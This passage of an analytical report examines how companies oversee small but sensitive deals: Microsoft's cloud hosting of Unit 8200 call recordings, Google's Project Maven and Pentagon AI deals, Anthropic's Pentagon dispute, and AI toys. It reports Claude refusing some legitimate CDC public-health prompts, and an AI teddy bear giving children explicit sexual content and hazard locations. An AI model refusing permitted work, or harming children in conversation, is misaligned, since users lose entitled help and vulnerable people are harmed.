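The Siemens order is therefore the better evidence that small deals escape senior attention. No reseller stood between Siemens and the project, and no security rule kept the order from Kaeser. But the explanation that the order was too small to notice comes from Kaeser, who was under attack when he gave it, and it is a convenient one for a chief executive. Siemens staff may also have known about the controversy and decided that a lawful order for railway signals was not a matter for head office. In either case, a lower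 approval limit would have caught the order, but so would a rule that sent coal projects to senior management.

Size explains less in Capgemini's case. The subsidiary's separate board would still have had the authority to approve the first order if it had been ten times as large, and the ceiling was already big enough to get attention in most companies. The separation between parent and subsidiary, together with some lack of curiosity at the parent company, explains the facts better. Size may have mattered indirectly, because a subsidiary that brought in 0.4% of the group's revenue was easy to leave alone. Capgemini would probably have watched it closely, given its limited control, if it had brought in a fifth.

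Outsiders escalated the issue at both companies, and by then the choices had become expensive. Siemens was bound by a contract it could have declined a month earlier. Capgemini gave up a business with €80 million to €90 million in yearly revenue over a contract whose first order was worth less than $5 million. Siemens later changed what its salespeople have to check. Capgemini no longer owns the subsidiary whose contracting procedures Ezzat had promised to review, and it is unclear whether it now monitors its other subsidiaries more closely.

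## Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence: a sensitive customer run from a local office

Capgemini's leaders could cite a security agreement that separated them from their American subsidiary. Microsoft also said its leaders had not known what a customer of its Israeli sales office was doing, but it has not cited such an agreement. The customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, which intercepts communications much as the US National Security Agency does.

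On 6 August 2025 The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* revealed that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' mobile phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The report drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. The system began operating in 2022 and took in millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. Azure let officers keep almost everyone's calls, typically for about a month, and go back to the calls of anyone who later interested them. Three sources in the unit said this intelligence had helped prepare airstrikes. Several insisted it had also prevented attacks on Israelis.

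Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms of service. The unit may already have moved the recordings by then. *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that, according to The Guardian's sources, the unit had planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft published a closing summary of the inquiry on 4 June 2026, a few weeks after it announced the departure of the head of Microsoft Israel.

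### The meeting in November 2021

The project started near the top of the company. In November 2021 Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters near Seattle. According to internal records of the meeting that The Guardian saw, Sariel wanted to move as much as 70% of the unit's data into Azure, including secret and top secret material. Nadella suggested starting with certain "workloads" and moving gradually towards the 70%. According to the same records, he also said that "building the partnership is so critical".

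Microsoft disputes this account. A spokesperson told The Guardian that Nadella attended only the last ten minutes, that nobody discussed what the data contained and that he had not personally supported the project. Microsoft told +972 Magazine that the meeting's purpose was cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians.

These accounts conflict on whether Nadella backed the plan, but less on what he knew. Sariel does not appear to have mentioned phone calls, and +972 Magazine found no reference to Palestinians in the documents that summarise the meeting, so Nadella may well not have known what the files were. But if the records are right, a military spy agency was proposing to put most of its secret data on Microsoft's machines, and someone could have asked whose data it was. Nadella also chairs Microsoft's board, so at least one director had met the customer.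 There is no public sign that the other directors discussed the work before the press reported on it.

Lower-level staff seem to have known more. In early 2022 Microsoft engineers worked daily with engineers from Unit 8200 on extra layers of security for a separate area within Azure. The Guardian's documents suggest that the engineers understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some Israel-based staff had served in the unit and appeared to know what it hoped to achieve. One source thought the purpose was obvious once the unit had told Microsoft it was running out of space for audio files. Engineers had instructions not to name the unit, although Microsoft denies that the project was secret.

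### What a cloud contract leaves open

A cloud customer accepts general terms, opens subscriptions and pays for whatever it uses, such as gigabytes stored or hours of speech transcribed. Reviewers at the signing know who the customer is and perhaps what it plans to do, but not what it will do two years later. Nobody at Microsoft has to sign anything when the customer doubles its storage.

The Israeli military's use grew in this way. The trade publication DCD reported that the military's average use of Azure storage was 60% higher in the first six months of the Gaza war than in the four months before, and that its use of AI tools reached 64 times the level of September 2023. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune put the rise in military use of commercial AI products at nearly 200 times. The two AI figures evidently measure different things, but either increase would be easy to notice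 on a bill.

The services were ordinary. Microsoft has confirmed, for example, that it sold language translation to the defence ministry, a service that many harmless customers also buy. A reviewer looking only at the product would have found nothing unusual.

Microsoft also does not read what its customers store. Smith presented this as a matter of privacy in his September message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The rule is reasonable, since a hospital or a newspaper would hesitate to keep files with a company whose staff searched them for misuse. But it means a customer can break the terms of service for years without Microsoft seeing the evidence.

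Staff who serve a foreign military customer may need a security clearance from that customer's government. A clearance normally comes with a legal duty to keep secrets from people who lack one, who can include the employee's own managers. The barrier can therefore fall between an employee and their manager, not just between a parent company and its subsidiary, as at Capgemini. The Decoder, citing The Guardian, reported that Microsoft's inquiry examined whether Israeli staff felt divided loyalties between the company and the military. Microsoft has not said that a clearance kept anyone from reporting a concern, but it has since made the oversight of clearances one of its five areas for change.

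### Two inquiries and the records they used

Before Covington's inquiry, Microsoft had already conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm in response to reports in January and February 2025 about the Israeli military's use of Azure. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that, after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it had found "no evidence to date" that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds.

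Four months later Microsoft had found evidence that supported "elements" of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said the finding was based on financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft nor Covington opened the ministry's files, so they could establish that the ministry was storing data in the Netherlands, but not what the recordings contained or what officers did with them.

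The two inquiries may have reached different answers partly because the first looked for harm in Gaza, while the second looked for mass surveillance and had a named unit and specific data centres to check. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the research group the Institute for Human Rights and Business, gives a harsher explanation. It argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Microsoft has not confirmed this, but Aaj News' *Microsoft Israel head to step down amid military surveillance inquiry* (2026) reported that the later inquiry focused on whether Israeli staff had been fully open with headquarters.

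The evidence that persuaded Microsoft to act came from its own business records. Headquarters could therefore have noticed that an intelligence agency was storing an enormous amount of data in the Netherlands, and asked why, without breaking its rule against reading customer data. Unit 8200 might have refused to answer or lied, and the records alone would not have revealed that the data were phone calls. Smith credited that finding to The Guardian's sources outside Microsoft, who "had information we could not access".

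### The head of Microsoft Israel leaves

In early May 2026, Microsoft announced, with no hint of a scandal, that Alon Haimovich, general manager of its Israeli sales and marketing office, would leave after four years. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a team from abroad had come to Israel some weeks earlier to examine the department that sold to the defence ministry. The team was investigating a claim that local managers had not been fully transparent about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the office's governance department also left.

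Globes also reported that Microsoft had put the office under Microsoft France instead of its regional management in Dubai. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reported that company sources denied this, though IHRB later treated the move as fact. Either way, headquarters appears to have lost confidence in what the local office was telling it.

The office had good commercial reasons not to ask awkward questions. In 2021 Microsoft had lost Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud tender, to Google and Amazon. Globes wrote that Microsoft chose Haimovich, who was well known for selling to the public sector, partly to keep and expand its government business despite this loss. A Microsoft statement quoted by The National (2026) praised the office for becoming one of the three fastest-growing in its group of comparable countries during his tenure. Reporting that a large customer was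 breaking the rules would have put some of that growth at risk.

But the local office can't explain everything. Haimovich took the job in about 2022, after Sariel had met Nadella, so he did not start the relationship. If his office hid things from headquarters, that would help explain why nobody intervened later, but not why nobody asked questions at the beginning.

### What Microsoft is changing

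Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* sets out five areas of work, based partly on suggestions from Covington:

1. better human rights checks before Microsoft signs contracts for national security work
2. closer oversight of staff security clearances in some countries outside the United States
3. periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project or the political situation changes
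4. more guidance for employees on acceptable use and on when to escalate a question
5. additional ways for employees to raise concerns

Microsoft describes the first of these as an enhancement of an "existing" process, so it already had a pre-contract review for national security customers, apparently triggered by the kind of work and not by its price. That is a sensible design for a customer like Unit 8200. But Microsoft has not said whether the Azure project went through the process in 2021 or 2022. If it did, the reviewers missed the danger or accepted it. Otherwise, the trigger failed or somebody bypassed the review. These failures need different remedies, and outsiders can't tell which one occurred.

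Even a good check before signing would miss much of what happened with Azure, because use grew afterwards. The third measure addresses this more directly. Microsoft plans to revisit its policies in light of an "evolving scope of work or intervening events", which describes both a war and a 64-fold increase in the use of AI tools. Its human rights team will also "reexamine triggers for added due diligence" and develop clearer routes for escalation. Microsoft has not said how much growth would prompt a closer look, or who would have to act on it.

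The new reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review, is a section of Microsoft's existing integrity portal where employees can report suspected breaches of the company's technology policies, anonymously if they wish. Smith announced it in the autumn of 2025. Staff had already protested before then, and in May 2025 one interrupted Nadella's speech at a company conference. But the protesters mostly lacked inside knowledge of the project, while the people who had it worked alongside the customer, and some had once served in the unit. A cleared employee might also break Israeli law by reporting secrets to headquarters, and Microsoft's promise not to retaliate would not protect them from the legal consequences. The channel will probably help most if the work on clearances also settles what such an employee may safely report, even if that is only that someone should look into a project.

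Most of these measures were still in progress when Microsoft announced them, and the company gave few dates.

### What the summary leaves out

The summary does not mention Haimovich, the other managers who left, the 2021 meeting or any contract values. Microsoft has not published Covington's findings in full or specified which services it disabled and which the Israeli military still uses.

In Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), published two weeks after Microsoft disabled the services, Deborah Brown called the decision "an important first step". Human Rights Watch also wanted a review of all the company's business with Israeli authorities, and pointed out that the UN principles on business and human rights, which Microsoft endorses, call for more careful checks in conflicts.

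The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, took a more favourable view. It wrote in May 2026 that Microsoft had shown more accountability than Google or Amazon, which also supply the Israeli defence ministry. But it objected that Microsoft had left the public to infer the connection between the inquiry and Haimovich's departure.

EFF had also signed Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, which five groups sent on 7 May. The groups wanted Microsoft to publish its findings in full and suspend any work that contributed to grave abuses. They also asked what business it still had with Unit 8200, and whether its review of sensitive AI uses would cover conflict zones. The summary four weeks later answered some of their questions about process, but not the one about Unit 8200.

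Shareholders have been less demanding. In July 2025, sixty investors who together held $80 million of Microsoft shares asked for a review of how the company monitors customers who misuse its AI tools. That December, shareholders rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks worked, The National reported.

Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continues. On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate the company over an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, the groups cited internal Microsoft records from a whistleblower, which they said showed that the company's Dutch servers processed some of the app's monitoring and security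 functions. If the records are genuine, Microsoft disabled services for one unit but continued to support another sensitive use.

### The sums involved

Nobody has published the total value of Microsoft's contract with the defence ministry, but reporters have found three smaller figures.

+972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported that the ministry paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024, or about $526 an hour. Internal documents from 2023 projected "hundreds of millions" of dollars in revenue from Unit 8200 over five years, which the table shows as a range of $200 million to $900 million. The table's last figure is the weakest because it comes from an article on a small Turkish news site, Haksöz Haber's *Soykırımın teknoloji ayağı*, and covers software licences for the Israeli government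 as a whole.

| Reported sum | Amount | Share of Microsoft's revenue for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering support, October 2023 to June 2024 | $10 million | 0.004% |
| Expected revenue from Unit 8200, per year | $40 million to $180 million | 0.02% to 0.08% |
| Software licences for the Israeli government | $125.4 million | 0.05% |

The first and last rows use Microsoft's revenue of $245.1 billion for the year to June 2024, and the middle row uses $211.9 billion for the year before.

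All of these sums are immaterial to Microsoft. At the low end, the expected yearly revenue from Unit 8200 was about the same share of group revenue as Siemens' signalling order. Yet Microsoft's executives noticed the account. They anticipated "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure, and one recorded that the unit's leaders hoped to expand the work tenfold. Nadella attended at least part of a meeting about it, which is unusual for a customer worth less than 0.1% of revenue.

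No public evidence shows that this work escaped review because it was small. The best-documented explanation for why the project went ahead is that executives wanted to win the customer. Nobody stopped it later, plausibly because the work was secret and the local office may not have been frank with headquarters, though the evidence for these reasons comes mostly from anonymous sources and from the measures Microsoft chose afterwards. The case therefore counts against the idea that harmful deals escape senior attention because they are small.

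The low cost of storing phone calls may have helped the account avoid scrutiny. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Azure servers in the Netherlands, or about 200 million hours of audio, although some of it may have belonged to other units. At two cents per gigabyte a month, roughly a standard list price for cloud storage, that much data would cost about $230,000 a month, or $2.8 million a year. The unit's customised area probably cost more, but a finance team watching for unusually large bills would have had little reason to flag this one.

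## Google's Project Maven and later Pentagon deals: small sums that executives knew about

Microsoft's executives valued Unit 8200 partly for the business it might bring later. Google Cloud had pursued US military work for a similar reason four years earlier. By September 2017 it had won work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label buildings and other objects in drone footage. The labels helped Air Force analysts identify targets. Google kept the work quiet until Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it in March 2018. Diane Greene, then chief executive of Google Cloud, told uneasy staff at a meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million.

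### The money Google expected

Google emails from September 2017 gave larger figures. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted a summary by Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team. Black put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She expected the budget to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. She also called Maven "directly related" to a plan to move the Defense Department to the cloud, apparently JEDI, a ten-year, $10 billion contract that the Pentagon had just announced.

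The table compares these sums with the 2017 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which was $110.9 billion.

| Sum | Amount | Share of Alphabet's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Greene's figure | $9 million | 0.008% |
| Google's part of the first deal, per year | $10 million | 0.009% |
| Expected Maven budget, per year | $250 million | 0.2% |
| JEDI, per year | $1 billion | 0.9% |

The first two figures are close enough that Greene may have been quoting roughly a year's revenue. Google's spokesperson declined to discuss the emails. The Intercept took the $250 million as Google's expected revenue, but Black's wording could also mean the budget for the whole programme. Google was getting 50% to 60% of the first deal, and the same share of $250 million would be $125 million to $150 million a year. Even the lower figure is about 14 times what Greene told the staff.

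None of these sums was material to Alphabet. They mattered more to Google Cloud. Its revenue had just reached about $1 billion a quarter, so $250 million a year would have been about 6% of its business. Black also reported that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless". Like the first order under Capgemini's contract ceiling, the first payment was a poor guide to what Google hoped to gain.

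### Who knew

Google worked on Maven through ECS Federal, a government contractor, and had no direct contract with the Pentagon. GitHub similarly sold to ICE through a reseller, but Google's arrangement also barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. Black told colleagues that the Defense Department would not mention Google without the company's approval.

These terms hid Google's role from the public and from most of its staff, but not from executives at Google Cloud. Black's email thread included Fei-Fei Li, the division's head scientist, and members of the communications team. Li warned that the contract would be "red meat to the media" and worried that the press might report that Google was secretly building AI weapons. She wanted to protect the "very positive images" of AI that she and Greene had been promoting. Black expected the news to leak or come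 out through a freedom-of-information request, and suggested that Google announce the deal first. It did not, and reporters broke the story six months later.

The published passages discuss how the contract would look and don't address whether Google should do the work, though the executives may have discussed that elsewhere. But Li had identified the main objection before most Google employees had heard of the contract, so a lack of senior attention can't explain why it went ahead.

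People inside the division also knew about the work. In October 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped lead Maven, visited a Google lab and met 50 members of the team. The following week a group from Google Cloud went to Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use the product.

There is less evidence about what Alphabet's board knew. Greene had been a director since 2012, so at least one board member knew about Maven by the time she spoke to staff, and probably well before. The published emails do not mention the board, and no public evidence shows when the other directors learned of the contract or whether they discussed it before the press reported it.

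Senior executives knew about Maven, so it is evidence against the idea that small deals go ahead because nobody senior notices them. Greene mentioned the deal's small size only after people had begun to object, as Friedman did the following year with the ICE licence.

### The AI principles and what they caught

About a dozen employees resigned, and roughly 4,000 signed a petition against the contract, according to Tom's Hardware. On 1 June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire the following March. It then published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had co-written an open letter against Maven, pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* that countries disagree about what those norms are, including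 for drone surveillance.

Google also set up internal groups, including a Responsible Innovation team, to review legal and ethical concerns about the use of its AI. Such concerns can arise in a contract of any size, so in principle potential harm triggered review, rather than contract value. Google's AI principles probably affected at least one very large deal. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

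The reviewers reached a different result on Maven itself. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote that another technology company would take over the work and run part of it on Google Cloud. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the company. Walker stressed that it would use basic computing and none of Google's AI services. That distinction was fair under principles about AI, but the drone programme that employees had protested against could still continue partly on Google's machines. Reviewers who look mainly at the product can approve almost any project if their own company supplies only a routine part of it. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, later took on Maven, which Tom's Hardware reports has grown into a $13 billion programme.

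Google removed the weapons pledge from its public principles in February 2025 but continued to review military work. On 11 February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after its entry had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The full article, which UAS Vision reproduced as *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, said Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed.

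Bloomberg's records, if accurate, are good evidence that a review can stop a deal that is tiny by Google's standards, although the review came only after Google had submitted its entry. Google said it evaluates hundreds of government opportunities a year but did not say how many get an ethics review.

### The classified agreement of 2026

Two months after leaving the contest, Google reached a much broader agreement with the Pentagon. It lets the military use Google's AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (28 April 2026). Classified networks are used for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. Under the reported terms, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Both sides agree that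 the system should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without proper human supervision, but Google cannot veto lawful government decisions.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the statement on surveillance and weapons gave Google no contractual guarantee. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. Google said in its defence that it was providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms. This is close to Friedman's argument that GitHub only sells a tool, although a duty to adjust the tool's safety filters on request weakens the comparison.

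The Jerusalem Post reported that Google's public-sector unit described the deal as an amendment to its existing contract. The Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Even the full $200 million would be about 0.05% of Alphabet's revenue for that year, which exceeded $400 billion. An amendment can also avoid a review that applies only to new contracts, even if it changes the permitted uses far more than the price.

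That does not seem to have happened here. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's models, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Hours before the news broke, more than 560 employees published a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, opposing the deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google's leaders went ahead and told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the military.

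By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the number on the 2018 petition. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it internally. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, making it harder to organise. Layoffs had also weakened employees' position. Google could also point to OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which had all accepted similar terms. Staff had reversed a decision that executives made without them in 2018, but in 2026 the executives signed the deal despite hearing their objections.

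### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic refused those terms. Its contract was no larger than Google's, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated the terms himself and publicly defended his position. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year that August, so the award could account for at most about 2% of its revenue.

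US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, many of them through other companies, of which Palantir was the best known. In November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business had announced that they would offer Claude to these agencies. The companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to a special version of Anthropic's usage policy. It was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see the military's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

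In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary.

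Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing laws had not anticipated. The Pentagon answered that the military must decide how to use its tools within the law, without a supplier's permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander could reasonably find that unworkable during an operation.

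The Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, Reuters reported. If so, the two sides disagreed more about whether a company could hold the military to those limits by contract than about what the military should do.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Amodei refused publicly the day before, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" do so. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

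Sales through contractors had added to the distrust. Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude in active operations that their contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor clearly allowed. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a vendor of software for military operations. Judge Lin's account does not name the vendor, although Palantir fits the description. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about ethics or about whether Claude could do the job, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. A company that sells through a contractor may have to ask the contractor how the customer is using its product, and in this case the Pentagon treated the question as hostile.

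Anthropic did not object to all weapons work. During the same negotiations, it entered the drone-swarm contest that Google later left, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported. Anthropic had judged its proposal to be within its own limits, but the Pentagon did not select it.

### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

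The appeals court in Washington, which was considering the other law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at saboteurs and hostile states, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

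On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

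The contract's price would have been a poor guide to what Anthropic stood to lose. The award could pay at most $100 million a year on average, but Anthropic told Judge Lin that the government's measures might cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times that amount. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Most of the possible loss came from the government's response to the disagreement, which nobody writing an approval table could have predicted. But Anthropic's leaders knew the dispute was over two uses they considered dangerous, and that was enough to bring the contract to the chief executive.

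### A dollar per agency

In the summer of 2025, AI companies also began selling to civilian agencies at prices unrelated to how many people would use the product. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the US government, announced in August that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT to executive-branch agencies for $1 each for a year. Anthropic matched the price. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic extended its offer to all three branches of government. Google then offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency.

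A department with 400,000 employees would pay $1, the same as a commission with 40. If 400 agencies had accepted Anthropic's offer, the company would have earned $400. The leaders of these companies obviously knew about the deals, which were good publicity and presumably a way to win customers who might pay more later. But under approval limits like those NeuGroup's member described, a junior salesperson could have signed any of them.

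The reach of these products became clearer when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Those that removed or suspended it within days included the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the health department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Some of them may not have bought it through the $1 offer, and some agencies were using Claude through other contractors.

Companies could partly correct for this if they sorted deals by the product's normal price. If a model usually costs $20 per user a month and an agency gives it to 100,000 people, the normal price would be $24 million a year. Under NeuGroup's example, a deal of that size would need the signature of the chief executive or chief financial officer.

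Even the normal price would not show whether a product suited an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for public health work.

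## AI toys: customers who sign up with a credit card

AI company executives knew about the deals that offered their models to government agencies for $1, but a small toy maker can buy access to the same models without anyone at those companies noticing. With self-service access, the toy maker opens a developer account online and never deals with a salesperson or negotiates a contract. Approval limits don't apply because nobody at the AI company signs anything.

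### How self-service access works

Details vary between AI companies, but the steps are roughly these:

1. The toy maker opens an account with an email address, enters a credit card number and accepts the provider's terms, including a policy on forbidden uses.
2. The provider's website generates a key, a long string of characters that identifies the account.
3. The toy maker writes instructions for the model, such as to talk like a friendly bear, and puts the key into its software.
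4. When a child speaks, the toy sends the words to the provider over the internet. The model produces a reply, and the toy reads it aloud.
5. The provider measures the text going in and out in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and charges the card.

The charges are small. In 2025 OpenAI's list price for its GPT-4o model was $2.50 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. Suppose a company has 1,000 toys in use, and each toy replies to a child 20 times a day. Each exchange might use 800 tokens of input, mostly the instructions and the recent conversation, and 50 tokens of output:

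cost of one exchange = (800 × $2.50 + 50 × $10) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0025

In a 30-day month the toys would have 600,000 exchanges with children, and the company would owe $1,500 for text, or $18,000 a year. That is about a tenth of the upper limit Friedman gave for GitHub's ICE licence. Turning speech into text and back would cost extra, and newer models have different prices. A provider's finance team would have no reason to look at a text bill that small.

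### What PIRG's testers heard

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four AI toys for its annual toy safety report in November 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). It could fully test only three, because the fourth, a $97 robot, kept losing its internet connection. The three were Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's model of the same name; Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy.

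The testers looked at inappropriate content, features that keep a child engaged, privacy and parental controls. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. Some conversations were brief and others lasted ten minutes to an hour. The testers set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default. With that model, it said where knives, pills, matches and plastic bags were likely to be, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. Its step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a different model, Mistral Large, which the testers had selected from a menu on FoloToy's website. Some later coverage didn't mention that the testers had changed models, which made it look as if OpenAI's model had given the instructions.

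The sexual conversations took place on GPT-4o. In short exchanges, Kumma tended to give a little information about mature topics and then change the subject, but in longer ones it became explicit. After a tester introduced one sexual topic, the bear explained it, listed several practices and asked which sounded the most fun. In another conversation, it brought up sexual role-play between teachers and students unprompted. PIRG conceded that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions and that the toys' answers varied between tries.

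The other two toys did better. Miko 3 said where to find matches and plastic bags, and Curio's Grok said only where to find plastic bags. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so OpenAI's technology may have been behind both a toy that mostly refused and one that did not. If so, much of the difference came from the safeguards each toy maker added.

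OpenAI told PIRG that its policies require developers to "keep minors safe", and that it gives them tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not establish whether toy makers had to use the tools. OpenAI also confirmed that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, which is hard to reconcile with allowing developers to put them in toys for small children.

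### A suspended developer returns

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its findings, according to an Ars Technica article in aggregoctt's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported that a spokesperson told NPR FoloToy had broken OpenAI's policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a time, but it was on sale again by mid-December. PIRG found that the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes.

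It is unclear which model the returning bear used. FoloToy claimed to offer GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, but OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access was still revoked. Landymore considered several explanations in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download without an account. It may also have gone through a reseller, since Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not clarify the matter.

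### PIRG signs up as a developer

In March 2026 PIRG published a second investigation, this time of the AI companies. Its researchers applied for developer access from five providers and noted what each one asked. They then tried to build a chatbot that behaved like an AI teddy bear, and succeeded on three platforms in less than 15 minutes each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News article, identifies the three platforms as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

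| Provider | Questions at sign-up | Built a test bear? | Rule for developers whose products reach children |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No substantive ones | Yes | Must keep minors safe |
| Google | No substantive ones | Yes | May not aim products at under-18s |
| Anthropic | Intended use, and whether the product was for minors | Yes | Must add age-appropriate safeguards and disclose that the product uses AI |
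| xAI | No substantive ones | Not reported | Its ban on under-13s is missing from its business terms |
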